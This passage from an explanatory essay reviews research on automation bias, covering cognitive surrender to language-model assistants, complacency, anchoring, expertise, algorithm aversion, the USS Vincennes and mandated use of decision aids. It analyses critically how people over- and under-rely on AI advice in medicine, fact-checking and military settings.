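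Language models offer a similar shortcut for reasoning. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave report three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. Many people first think the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p. Participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o as often as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

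In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people with access to the assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Having the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

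Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", when a person accepts an AI's answer without evaluating it and lets it replace their own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool for part of a task but keeps thinking, as a driver does with satellite navigation.

The figure of 79.8% overstates how much damage the assistant did, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer without it. If the people who consulted it would otherwise have solved 45.8% of the puzzles, like everyone else, the results imply that they solved only about 19% when the assistant was wrong. Bad advice would then have lowered their score by around 27 percentage points, a large effect, but they would have got about 54% of the puzzles wrong anyway. The rate at which people follow wrong answers also doesn't show whether they stopped thinking, which is what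 Shaw and Nave mean by surrender, or thought about the explanation and found it convincing.

### Why people stop watching a steady system

A person can also miss an error because her attention is already elsewhere when it occurs. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how this affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that it missed.

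For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than those with the variable one.

This result is the source of the common claim that reliable automation makes people complacent. The experiment supports the slightly different claim that consistency matters as well as accuracy, since the constant routines included poor ones as well as good ones. A plausible explanation is that people learn from each check whether the next is worth making. They keep learning something new when a system's performance changes, but when it stays the same, they form a settled view of the system and turn to the tasks they must do by hand.

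A consistently accurate system gives its user the least reason to keep checking it, because most checks confirm that it was right. An analyst whose system has labelled desert sites correctly for months is in much the same position as the participants with a constant routine. When the first delta image arrives, she still has the checking habits she formed on desert sites.

The simulator experiment measured how often people noticed malfunctions that the automation had missed, so it is evidence about complacency and omission errors. It did not test whether people accept wrong recommendations more readily from a steady system, but research on face recognition suggests that they may. According to *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a review of that research by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), people adjust their reliance to a system's accuracy even when they haven't been told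 what it is. When they learned after each decision whether they had been right, a run of correct advice also made them rely on the system more.

Some of this adjustment is sensible, and a better system can do less harm even if its users catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and its users catch 70% of the errors, so 30 get through. If an improved version is wrong in only 20 cases and users catch 20% of the errors, 16 get through. But if the improved version is wrong in 50 cases and users catch 30%, 35 get through, more than with the original system. Lower vigilance outweighs the improvement only when the share of errors that users miss rises by a larger factor than the number of errors falls.

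### The cost of checking

People also skip checks because checking means giving up something else. *The Development of Overtrust* describes a study in which participants imagined going on holiday and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. They could phone to check that the robot had worked, but they would then miss a jungle trip, which might be more entertaining. After a number of successful feedings, the robot failed. The researchers counted participants who chose not to call as overtrusting the robot.

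That label may be too hasty, because not checking can be the right decision. If a check would reveal any error, it is worth making when the probability of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the time and effort of checking. Suppose the analyst can look up a building's ownership in five minutes, and a wrong label would waste three hours of her colleagues' time. She should check whenever the chance of an error is above 5/180, or about 2.8%. If the system is wrong on 5% of desert sites, each check takes five minutes and saves an average of nine.

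If the only way to check the label is another satellite pass that takes eight hours of staff time, she should not order one even if she is sure the label is wrong, because losing those hours would do more harm than the error. She could instead report that the building's use is unknown. If the label might lead to an air strike, an error would do so much more harm that even a tiny chance of one would justify the eight hours.

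In practice, people rarely know the error rate for the case at hand, and the person who makes the check may not be the one who suffers from the error. The analyst loses five minutes of preparation for the briefing if she checks, while somebody else loses three hours if she misses an error. She can therefore skip a check that would have been worthwhile for the headquarters, even if she judges the system correctly.

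When people have a heavy workload, checking an automated aid takes attention away from their other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues confirmed this by having people monitor an automated routine with no other task to do. The participants then caught its failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether its reliability was constant or variable.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, time pressure made participants less accurate on their own but did not make them follow wrong advice more often. About half of them had 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the assistant, this group was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 46.9% for those without the limit. When they consulted the assistant and its advice was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without the limit.

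The table compares the accuracy of participants who consulted the assistant on at least two puzzles with the accuracy of all participants on the puzzle without it.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Assistant right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Assistant wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

With a time limit, right advice helped more (38.7 points versus 33.1) and wrong advice did less harm (20.5 points versus 26.5), because people in a hurry would often have been wrong on their own. These figures are approximate, since frequent users may differ from other participants. Still, they suggest that relying on an aid under a deadline can be reasonable for someone who would otherwise do badly. It is riskier for an expert who could have found the right answer in the time available.

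### Seeing the answer first

Anchoring is the tendency for a first figure or answer to pull later judgements towards it. An analyst who sees "munitions depot" before studying the image may look for features of a depot and give less thought to what else the building could be. Kokje and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people used an AI's verdicts in their decisions about faces even when told to ignore the verdicts.

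In one of their experiments, 86 people recruited online in Germany judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. An AI system had already judged every pair and was right about 92.5% of them. In one part, participants saw its verdict alongside the photographs. In another, they first decided alone, saw the verdict only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their answer.

People agreed with about 28% of the wrong verdicts they saw at the start. When people first answered alone, without seeing a verdict, their answers matched 26% of the wrong verdicts. Strong anchoring would have produced a much larger difference. The advice therefore probably did not cause most of the apparent over-reliance, because the photographs that misled the system also misled people.

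The comparison rests on only three wrong verdicts per person in each part, so it can't rule out a moderate anchoring effect. Matching faces is also a quick yes-or-no judgement. Anchoring could well be stronger when an expert has to build an answer from a lot of evidence, because an early answer can influence what evidence she looks for.

Deciding first made people less likely to accept a wrong verdict when they saw one, with acceptance falling from 2.12% to 0.9% of all decisions. But in another 1.92% of decisions, people made the same mistake as the system, so they saw no verdict and had no reason to reconsider. In total, they agreed with wrong verdicts in 2.82% of decisions, more than the 2.12% when they saw the advice from the start. They also rejected correct advice less often, in 4.01% of decisions compared with 5.58%, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two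 arrangements.

In another of the experiments, 80 participants could choose when to see the system's verdict, and they asked for it on about a quarter of the pairs. They followed advice they had requested more than advice that appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask when they are undecided. An expert who consults a system only on her hardest cases may therefore be especially open to its answers.

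### Responsibility shared with a machine

People who share responsibility for a task may each put in less effort than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. The same may happen when a person shares a task with a machine. After Skitka's first experiment, students rated how much the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. Those who gave higher ratings tended to make more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. However, students gave these ratings after the flights, and some may have cited the aid's responsibility to explain their own lapses.

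Skitka's team tested whether adding a second person would reduce these errors and found that pairs did no better than people flying alone. Of the 144 students in the experiment, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, crews, including people flying alone, missed 1.85 of these events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions.

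A parallel study at NASA found that professional pilots working in pairs made these errors too, although it had no solo pilots for comparison. The student co-pilots were busy with arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence about a reviewer whose only job is to check. But many second reviewers in offices and headquarters have other work to do. A section chief who approves forty labels may assume that the analyst has looked at each image, while the analyst assumes that the developers have tested the system on that type of site.

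### Skills that weaken without use

The mechanisms described so far affect experts who could find the error if they looked. Years of using an aid may also weaken the skills they need to find it. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres by instruments, without automation. Their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence, although they believed they were still highly skilled. Gillen suspected that their skills had declined because pilots seldom fly this way in modern cockpits. The study had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it can't show how far their skills had declined or why.

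Over-reliance on automation may weaken thinking skills as well as manual ones. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reported on research indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations. Losing this skill matters more with decision aids, whose users seldom do anything by hand. An officer who has spent two years approving a system's courses of action has had little practice devising her own and may struggle to see what a bad one leaves out.

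*Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, from MIT News, describes a study that offers some evidence of a similar decline among people who use language models to judge whether news is true. Participants became worse at detecting false news, though roughly a quarter of them felt they were improving. The researchers classed a fifth of the participants as "Dependency Developers", who gradually moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance.

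Losing skill does not necessarily make people more willing to follow a system. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites recent work suggesting that people's confidence in themselves may influence their reliance on AI more than their confidence in the AI does. Pilots who wrongly believe that their skills are intact might therefore override good advice. Skill loss more certainly makes human checks less useful, since a person who can no longer do the task well may inspect a wrong answer carefully and still approve it.

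### Does expertise protect?

Expertise should protect against bad advice, because experts can often recognise wrong answers that novices would miss, and people who feel confident in their own knowledge tend to rely less on AI. Researchers have tested this most directly in medicine, where they can compare how people with different amounts of experience read the same images.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known of these experiments, which Dratsch and colleagues ran in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting findings in breast images. A supposed new AI system suggested a category for each one. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

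| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still misread over half of those images. Moderate experience helped very little. The figures include no score for the same radiologists working without suggestions, so part of each gap may reflect help from correct advice. The researchers also simulated the AI system and chose how often and in what way it would be wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong advice can sway even very experienced specialists, but not good evidence of how often a real product would sway them.

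Another medical experiment found much stronger protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), reading each scan once with AI markings and once without. Some markings were false alarms on harmless features that can resemble an aneurysm.

On the scans where the AI gave false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers gave 19 such ratings both times, so by this measure the false alarms did not affect them.

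With so few readers, chance could explain some of the difference between the two experiments. The difference in tasks may also have contributed. A specialist who knows the harmless look-alikes can resolve a false alarm on a brain scan by examining the spot it marks. A wrong BI-RADS category doesn't direct the reader to a particular spot, and neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart. Expertise may protect people best when the advice is definite and quick to check.

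Expertise may help less when the system gives no alert, because nothing then prompts the expert to use her knowledge. Mosier's team found that more experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects novices and experts alike and that simple practice does not overcome it. If complacency depends on where operators direct their attention, practice might even strengthen it, since skilled operators have learned which instruments they can usually ignore.

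More specific training can help reduce commission errors. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, students who were told only that they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those who were taught about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one had a reliable effect. None of the training reduced omission errors. Even after the most successful training, students followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen.

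General reasoning ability offers some protection, but the evidence is inconsistent. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, while those who trusted AI more were more likely to. The second experiment replicated the link with trust but not the one with intelligence.

There is less experimental evidence on military decisions. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated drone-strike decisions in which participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty. After participants chose, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. Its disagreement gave them no information about the target, but it still led them to reverse their identifications and their decisions about whether to kill. It made no difference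 whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and a more humanlike appearance increased trust only modestly.

The participants were not soldiers and had no training in identifying targets or experience of systems failing them in the field, so the experiment is better evidence about people facing an ambiguous image than about trained officers. The images were also deliberately hard to judge, which makes a second opinion attractive even to someone who doesn't particularly trust machines.

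*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, found more resistance. Participants advised by a robot often questioned whether it understood morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody described following its advice blindly. Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, for example that fewer people would die.

The difference may lie in the question, since people can doubt that a computer understands the value of a life and still assume that it is good at recognising a rifle in a blurred picture. But people's written accounts of their decisions are weak evidence of how they made them, because a person who has adopted a system's answer can usually find reasons for it afterwards. Skitka's students underrated their aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

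### From the laboratory to real stakes

To study how people respond to wrong advice, experimenters supply far more of it than most organisations would tolerate. The radiologists received wrong suggestions for 30% of the later images, and Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time. The results could therefore overstate or understate the problem in real use. Real users see fewer errors, but they also get less practice at noticing them and have more reason to expect the next answer to be right.

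Participants in experiments also have little to lose, whereas a radiologist who misses a cancer may harm a patient and face an inquiry. Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, gives some idea of how much motivation matters. Roughly half the participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted an assistant that was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants.

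They still followed most of the wrong answers. The experiment also combined payment with feedback, so it is unclear which of the two made people more careful. The distinction matters for predicting how professionals behave, because their work often has high stakes but slow feedback or none. For example, an intelligence analyst may care a great deal whether a building is a depot but never find out.

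Most experiments remove options that professionals have at work, such as asking a colleague, requesting more data or postponing a decision. Professionals may also use the same system every day for years, and no laboratory session lasts long enough to reproduce the habits or loss of skill that could result. The error rates in these experiments therefore can't be used to predict error rates in a headquarters or a consulting firm.

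Researchers could not ethically plant wrong recommendations in a real strike or diagnosis to study why experts accept them, so much of what is known about high-stakes decisions comes from incidents.

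## Do experts trust AI too much or too little?

By planting wrong advice in experiments, researchers learn how often people follow it, but they learn less about how often people reject correct advice. If experts make both mistakes, telling them to be more sceptical could make their decisions worse.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both too much and too little trust in AI in a military task. They cite a 2015 paper on algorithm aversion, in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make errors. They suspected that a person's knowledge of AI would influence which mistake they made.

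### Does knowing about AI help?

In one study, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten more aircraft for seven or ten seconds each, with some identifying features partly or completely hidden. They gave a first answer, usually received advice that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

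Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into a single score. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. The researchers conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to avoid it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot come closest to relying on it appropriately.

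The switching rates alone can't support that conclusion, because they don't show whether people were right to switch. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct, so it was wrong about half the time, even when they described the algorithm as extensively tested. A switching rate of 25% might therefore be too high or too low. The 16% figure is also based on few people, since about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on an index that ran up to 0.86.

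Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among those who knew the most about AI, nearly 70% of the switches the researchers scored replaced a wrong answer with a right one, compared with about half among those who knew little. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people choose when to take advice, which matters more than how often they take it.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public could stand in for military personnel because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ on this task. They later tested that assumption with a colleague.

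### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They emailed invitations to 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

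The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and the advice was either right or wrong, which made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

The researchers measured errors only for AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide. They coded following wrong advice as automation bias and failing to follow right advice as algorithm aversion. Both labels are broader than the definitions used so far. Automation bias here covers any commission error, whatever its cause, and algorithm aversion includes people who kept their answer because they felt sure of it.

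| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Coded as automation bias | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Coded as algorithm aversion | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice, after adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |

Cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public, but the two groups rejected good advice at almost the same rate. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets' trust is better calibrated, and that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

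The second conclusion probably reflects how the researchers counted. They describe selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, this should have happened in about half of the rounds with AI advice. But the totals in the table are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, which four of the nine conditions involved: about 1,560 for the public and 524 for the cadets. The totals therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft hostile, learned that the AI agreed and kept her answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

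This could account for most of the apparent aversion. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in the practice rounds, and half of the advice was correct, their first answers would have matched correct advice in about 38% of all rounds, compared with 26% for the public. The public would then have actually rejected good advice much more often than the cadets did, although the timed rounds may have differed in difficulty from the practice ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that aversion is common, and its results may understate how well the cadets used good advice.

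The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers. Its summary tables give 23% for the public and 14% for cadets, apparently across all rounds with advice. The text gives 11.6% and 6.5%, described as unadjusted averages. The paper doesn't explain why the two sets differ. Cadets switched less by either measure, but the size of the gap between the groups is uncertain.

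### Are the cadets better calibrated?

The cadets may have followed wrong advice less often because they were better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests, while a cadet who can recognise the aircraft has good reason to reject that advice when it is wrong. The two could therefore behave differently even if they had the same attitude to AI.

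The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it. However, five practice rounds are too few to measure skill well. A person who guesses every time has a 19% chance of getting at least four right, so the adjustment probably did not remove all of the difference in skill. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in this analysis, which makes it harder to credit the cadets' AI education for their results.

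The groups differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had given many people experience of fluent but false answers. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI changed little in those years, but they did not survey a new public sample to check. All the cadets came from one American institution, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public sample.

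The best evidence for calibration is how the cadets responded to the description of the adviser. By the figures in the text, they changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when testing was incomplete. The public's rates barely differed, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets seem, sensibly, to have treated testing as evidence of reliability. But the description did not indicate whether the advice in this experiment was right, so the result doesn't show that they could detect errors.

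It is unclear how far this applies to serving officers. Cadets made each decision in a few seconds, with no lives at stake and no superior waiting for an answer. They also could not make omission errors, because everyone answered before seeing any advice. In *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

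Still, other research suggests that people over-rely less on AI in work they know. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes four studies that found no automation bias, and all four gave experts tasks from their own field. Three other studies with experts and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it than studies of online workers did. The survey suggests that online workers have little incentive to review advice carefully. But the set of studies is small, and in the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

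### The USS Vincennes

Kahn and colleagues warn that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias, and give the USS Vincennes as an example. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. All 290 people aboard died, as Time reported in *Blaming Men Not Machines*. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

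Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the inquiry found that the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. The crew misinterpreted the Aegis data and concluded that the aircraft was flying at the speed of a fighter and descending, possibly to attack. These findings support a narrower claim than Kahn and colleagues make. They show that Aegis tracked the aircraft's movements correctly, not that it identified the aircraft as an airliner.

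The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a further complication in the case. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number, and the captain, Will Rogers, knew the airliner as 4474. The computer then switched the airliner to 4131, the number another American ship, the USS Sides, was using for it, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, his crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

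*The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, treats the mix-up over track numbers as one possible explanation for the confusion. If this explanation is correct, the crew received accurate information about the wrong aircraft, partly because of how the system handled the numbers. They did not distrust the computer. The shootdown shows that people can make a terrible decision while a system holds the correct data, but it is a doubtful example of algorithm aversion.

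It also includes a clearer case of excessive deference. The commander of the Sides, David Carlson, had watched the aircraft climb on his own radar and correctly judged it to be a civilian airliner. He didn't pass on his assessment because he assumed the Vincennes had a better picture from its Aegis radar.

### When does a person improve on the system?

One incident can't show whether experts more often trust AI too much or too little. A broader test is whether people with AI advice do better than the person or the system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

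People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on this scale, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, both with the same type of participants and equally accurate AI.

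| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With hotel reviews, participants could have scored 73% by always following the AI. They scored lower because they overrode more of its right answers than its wrong ones. With birds, they knew enough to correct many of the AI's errors while accepting its help elsewhere. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

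In over 95% of the systems reviewed, people made the final decision, so the average loss when the AI was better came from people departing from its advice in the wrong cases. This is strong evidence that under-reliance matters, but it doesn't rule out over-reliance in the same experiments, since someone can reject ten correct answers and accept five wrong ones in a single session.

The type of participant made no significant difference to the results, and neither did showing people explanations or the AI's confidence. But the results varied widely between experiments, and the AI systems tested are now old. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people working with AI got 81.7% of quiz questions right, while people alone got slightly more than a third right. Even choosing the best AI on the team for each question in hindsight would have got only about three-quarters right. The teams rarely overruled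 the AI, and only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both of the AI responses they saw. People who know little about a subject may be right to follow the AI on most questions.

### Radiologists who underuse good predictions

Experts have more knowledge to contribute, but they can still combine it badly with an AI's predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients, and varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI estimated the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone. The researchers judged accuracy by comparing each assessment with the combined opinion of five specialists.

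The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have improved by copying it. Seeing its predictions moved their assessments about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced accuracy when it was unsure. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history did improve their accuracy, which suggests that they could add useful information to the AI's reading of the image.

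To explain this, the researchers used a model of how people combine evidence. It works with odds, so a probability of 40% becomes 2 to 3. In simplified form:

ln(final odds) = *b* × ln(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × ln(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its report should multiply the odds. An ideal decision-maker gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (*b* = 1) and her own (*d* = 1), and counts only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own (*b* was smaller than *d*). They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

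An invented example shows how these mistakes can push an estimate in opposite directions. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI also reports 40%. The AI's figure corresponds to odds of 2:3, six times the starting odds of 1:9. If the AI had independent evidence, the radiologist should multiply her own odds by 6, which would raise her estimate to 80%. But if the AI has only noticed the same shadow, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 40%. In that case, a radiologist who treats the evidence as independent but gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5) ends up too high, at 62%, even though she discounted the AI's report.

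Now suppose the AI has independent grounds for reporting a 1% chance. Her estimate should fall from 40% to about 6%. If she gives the AI's report half weight, her estimate falls only to 17%, so she under-relies on the AI when it is most useful. The same attitude to the system produces over-reliance in one case and under-reliance in the other.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. The exact division may not apply to current products, because the researchers used an academic model published in 2019. The participants also read old cases, although they were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who originally assessed the patients.

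### How an average hides both errors

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found a similar mixture of mistakes in fact-checking. In the study, 1,501 ordinary Americans recruited online each judged whether 30 statements were true. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate, made without web access, of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true.

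Participants got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI, because their losses on some statements almost exactly cancelled their gains on others. They did worse than the AI when it gave a statement less than a 33% or more than a 69% chance of being true. When it was completely unsure, at 50%, they got about 62% right, compared with the 50% expected from following it.

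Participants also spent about 40% less time on statements when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. Checking less was reasonable because the AI was most reliable on those statements, but participants still overrode it too often. The researchers attribute this mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

The radiologists underused AI for a different reason. In an interview for Krass's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Moehring said that they judged their own accuracy well but gave too little weight to the AI's. Showing people their own mistakes might therefore help the fact-checkers more than the radiologists, who would need to learn how reliable the AI is.

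Under-reliance on AI in ordinary cases does more harm as AI improves. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best possible division of statements between people and the AI would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving all of them to the AI. That estimate covers statements drawn from Wikipedia. It doesn't show what would happen in cases outside the model's competence, where people may still need to overrule it.

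A general warning about AI can make people trust it too little instead of too much. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that telling people an AI was overconfident made them less likely to accept its wrong advice but more likely to reject its right advice. A manager therefore couldn't tell whether decisions had improved just by seeing that staff were overriding the system more often.

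An average rate of trust is a poor measure of whether experts rely on a system appropriately. An analyst who rejects the system's correct labels on desert images and accepts its wrong labels on delta images trusts it too little and too much in the same shift. Her section chief could discover this only by checking the labels on both kinds of image against what was on the ground.

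## What changes when people are ordered to use the system?

An analyst who trusts the system as much as its reliability warrants may still file labels she doubts if her section chief insists on the system's label in every report. How often she does so depends on how she is pressured and on the penalties for disagreeing.

### Four forms of mandated use

The mildest form is an order to use the tool. The analyst has to run every image through the system, but she can still write whatever label she thinks is right. An order to follow the output, such as the section chief's rule, takes that freedom away. A target for how far staff may depart from the system's recommendations has much the same effect, because staff can meet it only by agreeing with the system most of the time.

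A fast pace can have the same effect without any rule about the system. Suppose the analyst has four hours to label forty images, and needs four minutes to label each one and another twenty to check a label properly. Labelling takes 160 minutes, which leaves time for four checks, so at least 36 labels go unchecked however many she doubts. If her chief raises the quota to 55 images, she has time for only one check, and at 60 she has no time for any.

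An organisation can also remove the staff or method that people could use instead of the system. If the headquarters disbands the team that used to read images by hand, an analyst may be free to reject the system's label but have nobody to supply a better one. This is probably the hardest form to undo, since a manager can withdraw a rule quickly but may need years to train new image interpreters.

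When the pressure to follow the system comes from the pace of work or a lack of alternatives, managers can truthfully say that nobody has to follow it. They may not have intended the pressure. For example, an order to use a fast tool raises output, and managers then come to expect the higher output.

### Why an expert follows advice she doubts

A simple model shows how penalties can lead an expert to follow advice that she thinks is wrong. Suppose the advice is either right or wrong, and that she gets the right answer if she overrides wrong advice. Let *p* be her estimate of the probability that the advice is wrong. Let *B* be the penalty for overriding right advice, and *F* the penalty for following wrong advice. A penalty can be anything from an awkward conversation to dismissal.

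If she follows the advice, her expected penalty is *p* × *F*. If she overrides it, her expected penalty is (1 − *p*) × *B*. An expert who cares only about protecting herself will follow the advice whenever the first figure is smaller, which means whenever

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *F*)

With equal penalties the threshold is 50%, so she follows advice that she thinks is more likely right than wrong. If *B* is four times *F*, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. An analyst who is 70% sure that a label is wrong then enters it anyway, because she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for following it and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for overriding it.

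Such lopsided penalties can arise without anyone designing them. Suppose the section chief would be equally annoyed by either mistake, but he reviews every override and hears about only one in four of the wrong labels the analyst accepts. Her expected penalty for following wrong advice is then a quarter of what it would be if he heard about them all, and the threshold is again 80%.

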